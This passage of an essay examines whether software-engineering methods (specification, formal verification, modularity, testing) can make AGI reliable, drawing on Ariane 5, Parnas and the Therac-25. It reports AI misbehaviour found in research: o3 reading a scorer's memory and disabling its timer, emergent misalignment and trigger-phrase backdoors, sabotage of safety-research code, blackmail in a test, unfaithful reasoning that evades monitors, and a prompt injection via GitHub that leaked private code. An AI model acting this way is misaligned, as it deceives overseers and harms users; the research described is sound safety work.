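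The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this kind of work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA explains that it dropped the plan because it expected general models to acquire many of the abilities soon anyway. ARIA also notes that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in every case.

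Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone decide what to prove. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's description of the programme as of May 2026, Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For example, an AI that could have verified all of Ariane 5's software overnight would still have needed someone to give it the right trajectory.

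### Parnas's case against missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the resulting programme and resigned from it in June 1985. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software it needed. Three of his reasons were:

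- **Unknown requirements.** The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day.
- **No realistic trial.** No large software system had ever gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions, and only a nuclear war would provide those.
- **No time for repair.** Military software became reliable because people fixed it in use. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile attack would be over too soon for this.

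He didn't think proofs would help. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. Even if size were no problem, he wrote, "the lack of specifications would make the notion of a formal proof meaningless."

The AI pioneer John McCarthy objected in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, because undecidability theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular one. The later seL4 proof also covers far more than 500 lines of code. But these points answer only the objection about size. A proof about missile-defence software would still need a specification of the enemy's decoys.

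Parnas's point about unknown requirements applies even more strongly to AGI. He could list eight functions that missile defence had to perform, from giving warning to checking whether each shot had destroyed its target, but he lacked facts about the enemy. AGI developers lack both a list of functions and facts about their opponents, who include people looking for inputs that will get a model to help with a crime.

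The lack of a realistic trial is a problem for only some of an AGI's tasks. People can try it on tax forms and computer code for months before letting it run a power station. But some tests would be as dangerous as real use, such as giving a system enough power to do irreversible harm to see whether it does. Developers can also usually withdraw or retrain a model that misbehaves, and they would run out of time only if it did great damage quickly, as Tallinn feared. Whether these two premises hold therefore depends on how much power people give an AGI and how suddenly, but the requirements stay unknown however cautious people are.

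Parnas also thought that reliable design depends on experience with similar systems, which missile defence lacked. AGI will have the advantage of many predecessors. But Ariane 5's engineers also had a successful predecessor, and its success was their reason for not changing the software.

### What developers use instead of a specification

Parnas distrusted the AI of his day because its programmers added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules missed, and the resulting behaviour was hard to understand or predict. Training adjusts a model in a similar way, but on a far larger scale and without written rules. Developers still need some way to define what they want training to produce, and they use several substitutes for a specification.

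Pre-training has an exact target, the next piece of text, but few people want a model just to predict text. In training by reward, developers want useful and honest work but have to score something they can measure. Some developers also write guidelines in English, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. These guidelines are the closest thing to a specification, but the model's training determines how it applies them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). A specification in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2.

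A score is a poor substitute for a specification if a system can raise the score without doing the work. In June 2025, METR measured how often OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, did this. One task was to make a program run faster, and a scoring program checked the answer and timed the run. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so the program would have earned an excellent score without being any faster.

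METR found reward gaming of this sort in about 30% of o3's 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In 1,087 attempts at a broader set of tasks, mostly in software, the rate was 0.7%. METR thought the rates probably differed because the model could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. The rate therefore depends heavily on opportunity, and neither figure measures how often a model would do this in ordinary use. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user intended such behaviour, and every answer was no. So the model could recognise what people wanted, but its training had rewarded high scores.

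A more exact target doesn't necessarily help. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is defined with mathematical precision. Yudkowsky writes in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that, after discussions with the Singularity Institute, Hutter eventually accepted that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its own reward button. This would meet its specification perfectly. The precision was still useful, because it let people find the problem by reading the equations.

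### Whether an AGI could be correct

Some argue that correctness loses its meaning for AGI because there is no list of the tasks an AGI may receive. A program is correct if it meets its specification, which defines the acceptable results for each task the program may receive. Without a list of tasks, they argue, an AGI would have no specification to meet.

A system can have a specification even if nobody can list all its tasks. There are infinitely many programs that people could give to CompCert, but its specification covers them all by requiring the translated program to behave as the original does. A rule for AGI might be "do what the user asks, within the law". This also covers every task, but nobody can check results against it in the same way, because a request in English, unlike a C program, has no agreed mathematical meaning.

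AGI therefore lacks a standard that people can apply to every task, although some tasks do have one. A checker can establish whether an AGI's proof of a theorem is correct or whether its program meets a formal specification, but there is no specification for how to reorganise a hospital.

### Specifying limits

People may be able to specify what an AGI must never do, even if they can't specify everything it should do. Dalrymple and colleagues build on this idea in their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Their simpler examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without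 the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, raises two objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for verification tools to analyze. The proposal can avoid this problem by having a verifier check each plan the AI produces instead of the weights. His second objection is that the proposal only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world.

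Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers verified software for the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only the software's internal workings. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a whole human body over several years, while in 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

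*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. We can guarantee that a machine stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to block any virus that might get in. This cautious rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

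The reply succeeds against the demand for a complete simulation, but the virus example also shows that a limit can miss what people wanted. A verifier might prove that something can't infect a cell by a particular route, but people care about whether it is harmless. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells, and a check on whether a virus can enter cells wouldn't cover that.

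Errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. People therefore need good evidence about ε. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a world model is safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through what the system observes, how it evaluates plans, or how it carries them out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that people can analyse mathematically, which might make ε easier to estimate.

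*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, recommends it for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who gets it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. This seriously limits the proposal's use for AGI, since much of an AGI's work would be talking to people.

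ARIA's programme has narrowed in the same direction. It began in 2024 with the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In late 2025 its leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall.

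Specifying limits therefore preserves part of what correctness used to mean. "This system never opened that valve" would be as clear a claim about an AGI as about a thermostat, and in some cases engineers could prove it in advance. But a system can respect every limit and still be useless, for example by doing nothing. People would have to judge the open-ended part of an AGI's work roughly as they judge a doctor's work, which has no specification either. They do that by comparing the doctor's decisions with what other competent doctors would have done, and such a comparison becomes harder once a system is better than anyone available to judge it.

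## Modularity

Nobody can keep all of a large program in mind, so programmers work on one part at a time. Modularity makes this possible. A modular program is divided into parts that interact only through known interfaces, so people can understand, change and test each part separately. If an AGI were modular, people could check it part by part, and repairing one ability would not affect the others.

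### What a module hides

Cutting a program into pieces doesn't make it modular if every piece depends on the details of the others. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) showed this with a program that indexes lines of text. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then lists all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. "Pride and Prejudice" also appears as "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

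Most programmers would write one module for each stage of the work: reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing them. The reading module packs the characters into memory, four to a machine word, and the other modules access them there directly. In Parnas's alternative, a single module handles storage. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 7, and contain no information about where or how that character is stored.

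In both designs, if the lines start to arrive in a new format, programmers have to change only the module that reads them. But if there are too many lines to keep in memory at once, programmers have to change every module in the first design, because all of them rely on how the lines are stored. In the second design, they have to change only the storage module. Parnas concluded that each module should hide a design decision from the rest, especially one that is likely to change.

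He also pointed out that the two versions might be identical once a machine has translated them into runnable form. They differ only in the text that people read and change. This matters for trained systems because their weights are the runnable form, and nobody has a second version divided into parts that people can read and change.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a definition that doesn't depend on source code. It calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Simon's example is a perfectly insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Some hours after the heating goes off, all the cubicles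 in a room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at one temperature. Between those times, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

Ordinary software has been modular only to a degree. Parnas noted that the systems people usually cited as failures were highly modular in the conventional sense. He also found a mistake in his own design, which fixed the order of the rotated lines when no other module needed it. Ariane 5's engineers reused a unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, along with its assumption about horizontal velocity. But programmers who discover a bad boundary between modules in written software can usually redraw it.

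### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that general intelligence could be modular, consisting of many AI services rather than a single system. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. The collection would be general because it would include services that develop new ones whenever no existing service could do a job.

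Much of his argument depends on separating learning from competence. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, the engineer could still solve problems. People normally learn and perform with the same brain, but AI developers train a system first and then release it. Each release "can be a fixed, stable software object", so developers can test it knowing that it won't change in use. To improve the system, they pool the experience of many copies and train a new release.

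Drexler thought this fitted established practice in software engineering, which specifies what a component does but not how. People would not need to understand how a service worked internally as long as they controlled the information, memory and computing power it received. They could also use independently developed services to check one another's work, which is hard to arrange inside a single system.

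Released models normally have fixed weights, as he expected. But they can still pick up a new task from examples in their input, and many agents now save notes that they read in later sessions. The product's behaviour can therefore change from week to week even when the weights stay the same.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the theory with Drexler, found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectual jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that services would remain competitive once one existed. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) gave the essay as an example of work that is hard to split into separate tasks. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and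 another the writing.

Ngo accepted that an AGI might have modules, but he objected to requiring modules whose roles people had specified or could understand, because systems that learn their own internal structure already outperformed systems with structures designed by people. Without that requirement, he noted, each lobe of the brain would count as a "service", and the theory would offer no extra safety. He added that people use much the same faculties for most tasks, so developers would save effort by building those faculties once, in one system. Somebody or something also has to combine the services. A program that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans for a long time, so it would resemble the AGI that the services were supposed to replace.

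Drexler gave several reasons to doubt that one integrated system would outcompete specialised ones. He asked what it would mean to train a single system on conversation, driving and AI research together, when developers had trouble getting skills to transfer between similar computer games. He also thought specialised components could be more reliable. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a general model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds, and the driving system could then use that model. Finally, he thought that fields such as organic chemistry and financial management overlap so little that combining them in one system would bring almost no benefit. The system would have to reproduce the division between them internally, where nobody could see it.

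Simon had offered a more general reason to expect complex systems to have parts. Two watchmakers assemble watches from 1,000 pieces, and each time they add a piece, the telephone has a 1% chance of interrupting them. One man's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that the first man takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Either way, anything complex that arises step by step is likely to be made of stable parts. Neural networks arise differently. Training adjusts all the weights together, and an interruption loses little work because developers regularly save copies. Any parts a network has must come from something else, such as the structure of its tasks.

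Events have mostly supported Ngo's view on whether there would be one system or many. Developers found that a model trained on a vast range of text could be adapted cheaply to almost any language task. If a separate system for each task costs $50 million to train, and a general model costs $1 billion plus $1 million for each task it is adapted to, separate systems are cheaper for up to 20 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, they cost $50 billion and the general model costs $2 billion. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems and that language models considerably weaken his argument against a single general one. He still thinks general models can fill narrow roles, and they often do.

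Dividing work among modules has lasted better than dividing abilities among them. In *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead model directing several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. The helpers had narrow assignments, but they were also general language models. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thought such systems were less suitable for most coding, where the parts of a job depend more on one another. Simon's account would predict roughly this result, because dividing work among models helps most when each can work for some time without information from the others.

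### Many parts or a few principles

How modular an AGI could be depends partly on what intelligence consists of, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence rested on a few deep principles. A human brain has much the same structure as a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times as large, yet people can do engineering and chimpanzees can't. He inferred that a few changes had improved nearly every kind of thinking.

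Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a large collection of tools and knowledge, each useful for only some tasks. He attributed much of humanity's success to culture, which lets people accumulate one another's discoveries. In a later post he compared a mind to a city. Cities improve because people improve thousands of things in them, and nobody expects a grand theory of cities to let one town suddenly outgrow the rest.

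In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone, with one fairly simple network, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that Go was a single task, and that the dispute was about how many different tools a system would need to do everything. Language models are better evidence because they do many tasks. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a basic one, and the same design works for law, chemistry and verse, which favours Yudkowsky. But the model can do chemistry only because people wrote a great deal about chemistry, which is closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated knowledge.

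An AGI could have many parts or come from a simple learning rule, and neither would settle whether its parts are separable. A city has thousands of parts, but a power cut stops most of them. A simple learning rule might produce a network whose abilities hardly affect one another. Researchers can test for this by changing one thing in a model and looking for effects elsewhere.

### When training spreads

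*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described the problem before language models became common, and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". Typical systems of the time predicted one thing, such as whether somebody would click on an advertisement, from many inputs. If "free" and "offer" usually occur together in spam, for example, training a spam filter might divide the weight between them. If a programmer then removes "free" from the inputs and retrains the filter, the weight on "offer" rises, although nobody changed it directly. Sculley and colleagues wrote that changes to the training data and settings have similar effects. Keeping several models separate and combining their answers didn't fully solve the problem, because improving one model could make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincided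 with the others'.

Learning from data doesn't always entangle a program's parts. Graham's spam filter calculates each word's probability from that word's own counts, so deleting "free" from its table doesn't change the probability for "offer". The parts become entangled when all the weights are fitted together, as in neural networks.

In a system with one task, a leak of this kind mostly affects accuracy, but in a general model it can change how the model treats people. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding help in which the reply contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humanity or gave users dangerous advice. The researchers also trained several comparison models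 and asked all of them eight selected questions.

| Extra training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Code with hidden security flaws | 20% |
| Secure code for the same requests | About 0% |
| Flawed code that the user had asked for, to teach a security class | About 0% |
| Flawed code only when a trigger phrase is present | About 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

On a broader set of questions, the model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what people ask. The models trained for the security class wrote the same insecure code as the misaligned one, so insecure code alone can't explain the change. The willingness to harm a user who hadn't asked for insecure code seems to be what spread. The trigger result is worrying because testers would see an almost perfectly normal model unless they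 happened to use the phrase.

Later work found the effect in other models and with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. The version of Betley and colleagues' work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported a new highest rate of about 50%, in a newer OpenAI model.

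*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), by the same group, looked for a reason. The group trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned. The general change also fitted the training examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights. Training apparently produces "give harmful advice" more easily than "give harmful advice about medicine and nothing else", even when every example is about medicine.

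All these researchers deliberately trained models on harmful material. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result from training that was closer to normal. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. When asked to work on the code for the researchers' own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the effect of training on the same actions depended on what those actions implied about the model's conduct.

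### When training stays where it was

MacDiarmid and colleagues found the opposite failure in the same model. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. They had wanted the training to improve its behaviour everywhere, and nobody had designed a boundary between the two settings.

Anthropic has continued to have this difficulty. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on situations resembling those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants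 Claude to follow also helped. Even so, *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Developers naturally draw boundaries by subject, such as coding and medicine, or by whether a rule is meant to apply everywhere. But training on flawed code also affected conversation, which developers expected to be separate, and good behaviour in chats did not carry over to agentic work as intended. Models may well be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with parts that interact only weakly, but developers can find the boundaries between those parts only by training a model and observing what changes.

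### Finding parts, and paying for them

Researchers have found parts inside models, some of which they can adjust separately. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after harmful training. One pattern of activity grew stronger after the training. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. The pattern was therefore something like a component, but it corresponded to a type of character and affected every subject at once.

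Some networks also divide their labour in unexpected ways. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts, and a small routing network selects which of them to use for each token. In an early translation system of this kind, the experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them roles. Drexler cited this as evidence that even a seemingly indivisible task encourages specialisation. But *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) found that a later model used nearly the same mix of experts for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and a collection of scientific preprints. The selection seemed to depend more on syntax than on subject, so deleting one expert would not remove the model's knowledge of biology.

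Developers can try to make a neural network's parts separable from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit could interact directly with only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The parts that remained were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

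The researchers could explain the whole mechanism for the quotation marks. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the network then copies this information to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers kept only these parts, but it failed when they removed them.

This is much closer to what Parnas meant by a module, since a person can understand the mechanism without understanding the rest of the network. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given size, making a model sparser made it easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep the mechanisms understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while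 leading models have many billions. A company that built an AGI this way would fall far behind competitors that didn't.

Cloud and colleagues (2024) propose a less demanding approach in *Gradient Routing*. Developers choose a subject and let training examples about it adjust only a chosen group of weights. They can later delete that group, which removes much of the model's knowledge of the subject but also does some damage to its other abilities. This lets developers decide where one boundary will be, but they have to choose the subject before training. It would be hard to do the same for a trait such as willingness to deceive, because nobody can label all the examples that contribute to it.

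### Boundaries around the model

Most developers in 2026 therefore keep the model whole and divide the rest of the product into parts. A coding agent typically consists of a model, a program that runs it in a loop, tools such as a file editor and a web browser, and permissions that limit what the tools can do. The tools are ordinary software. To use one, the model produces a request in a fixed format, and the tool returns a result. A programmer can replace one search engine with another, or fix a fault in the file editor, without retraining the model. If no tool in the product can make a payment or be used to reach one that can, the model can't make a payment, whatever text it produces.

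Replacing the model, however, can affect everything the product does, even if no other component changes. The new model may accept and return text in exactly the same format, so every connection still works. But a model's interface defines little more than that format, whereas the interface of Parnas's storage module defined what each request would return. The new model may therefore interpret the old instructions differently, use the tools in another order or stop sooner.

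The division also fails to keep information from different sources apart. The user's request, files and web pages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow instructions found in any of them. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker posted a message containing instructions for AI agents on somebody's public project. When the owner asked the agent to look through the project's messages, it followed the instructions, read the owner's private projects and publicly posted details from them. The tools for reading messages, reading code and publishing changes all worked correctly.

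Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with any two of these is much safer than one with all three, so examining each tool separately is not enough to judge the risk. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) warned that people could build risky systems from safe components, and that research on the specialised parts would have to extend to how they behave in combination. His 2019 report again listed unplanned, agent-like behaviour among interacting services as a problem that needed more research.

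Permissions can limit the damage an agent does, but only if the agent can't change them, as the developers of PegasusAI Studio recognised. A product can restrict which files an agent opens and which sites it contacts. It can't confine a disposition learned in training to one of the agent's jobs, because the same weights determine its next step whether it is editing code, reading email or checking another agent's work.

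## Testing and repair

Developers who can't check a model part by part can still test the whole model and fix what goes wrong, as programmers have always done. This approach assumes that someone can find a fault by reading the code, that tests show how the system will behave in use, and that a fault stays fixed.

Unlike most machinery, written software doesn't wear out. A program that handles an input correctly today will handle it correctly in ten years if nothing around it changes. Even so, all three assumptions held only partly, as a series of medical accidents in the 1980s showed.

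### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with radiation. It could aim a beam of electrons at a shallow tumour, or turn a much stronger beam into X-rays to reach a deeper one. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

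The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had adapted the software from older machines. One of these, the Therac-20, had separate circuits that stopped the beam if something was wrong. AECL didn't copy all of these safeguards and relied more on the software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, without explaining why. A manager told users that the software had had 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

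The accidents and the early repairs went like this:

1. In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL blamed a small switch, changed it, and told users that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude".
2. In December the modified machine in Yakima, Washington, burned a woman's hip in a pattern of stripes. The staff even X-rayed her heating pad, but they didn't suspect the Therac-25, partly because of AECL's figure.
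3. On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, corrected it to "e" for electrons, and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported too small a dose. The patient should have had 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose). He had probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. Two engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the hospital started using it again on 7 April.
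4. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction, and another patient received a fatal dose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could make the message appear. The fault depended on how fast the correction was typed. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

Two parts of the program ran at the same time. One set the beam and spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets, while the other positioned the turntable. If the operator changed the mode during those seconds, the turntable could move to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the program ever compared the turntable's position with the beam's settings.

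Engineers could find the fault in the code only after somebody had learned to reproduce it at will. It had gone unnoticed through years of use because few people typed fast enough at the wrong moment to trigger it. The Therac-20 had the same bug. In Chicago, it blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and edited the settings in unusual ways, but it hurt nobody there because the machine's separate circuits kept the beam off.

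AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators had used for corrections. In January 1987 a different bug caused another overdose at Yakima. A counter in the program could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. The third assumption therefore holds in a narrow form. A correct repair to written code usually lasts, but it may remove the wrong cause, and it doesn't reveal how many other faults remain. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing one bug after another does not make a system safe, and AECL's final changes included hardware to protect patients even if the software failed.

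Coding errors were an unusual cause of computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner write that most such accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. The Ariane 5 accident did too. In 2017, Leveson added in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this comes to about 5%, and if p is larger, a clean record is even less likely. After n trials without a failure, then, people can be 95% confident that

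p is no more than about 3/n.

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

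*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other way is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, then take a vote among their outputs. In theory this works if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions, they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

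Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can simulate enough service in about 16 days. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so this method doesn't speed up their testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion from another direction. They asked how confident somebody should be who knows only that a system has run for T hours without failing. On one natural way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

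T / (T + t).

Ten years without a failure justify only an even chance of ten more. A higher estimate needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how people designed the system.

Engineers of critical systems mostly avoid relying on reliability figures they can't demonstrate. Ladkin (2005) advises them to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates. Aviation authorities examine how a company developed its software, including whether the tests exercise every decision in the code, rather than asking for a measured failure rate. Some companies add formal proofs, and others reduce how much depends on the software. If a reactor has a second shutdown system that uses no software, the software in the first may need to work only 999 times in 1,000, and about 3,000 trials without a failure can support that.

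### Finding the cause in a trained system

When a trained system cheats or gets the date wrong, its developers look for causes inside the network, in the reasoning it writes out, and in its training data, because no line of code makes it behave that way.

Examining a model's internal workings sometimes reveals why it makes an error. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced one reason why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented facts. By default, a mechanism in the model made it decline to answer questions about people, but a familiar name suppressed that mechanism. If the model recognized the name but had learned little about the person, it made up an answer. Tracing an error to its cause in this way is close to what a programmer means by finding a bug. However, the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

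Written reasoning is easier to examine. In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). But the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. When Anthropic slipped hints into questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had changed its answer to match. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model.

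Investigators therefore change the situation and run the model again, much as Hager did with the Therac-25. When Anthropic investigates sabotage by models, it compares similar runs and treats the models' written reasoning with caution. *Why do models task game* reports experiments on why models score points without doing the task as intended. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on what it had reason to believe about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. Such findings are useful, but they usually don't let developers locate the fault in a model, as Hager's discovery let AECL find the faulty code.

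Developers might instead look for the cause in the training data, where they could delete the bad examples. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* narrowed the search to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training that teaches a model to imitate example answers. The researchers gave two Gemini models only pre-training and SFT, then compared them with the finished products. The results were very similar on most safety tests, so the later training by reward had apparently changed little. The researchers warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

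A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, looked for the training examples responsible for faults in Gemini, including sometimes denying that it was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly published model without these faults. Gemini 3 Flash showed both faults when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals.

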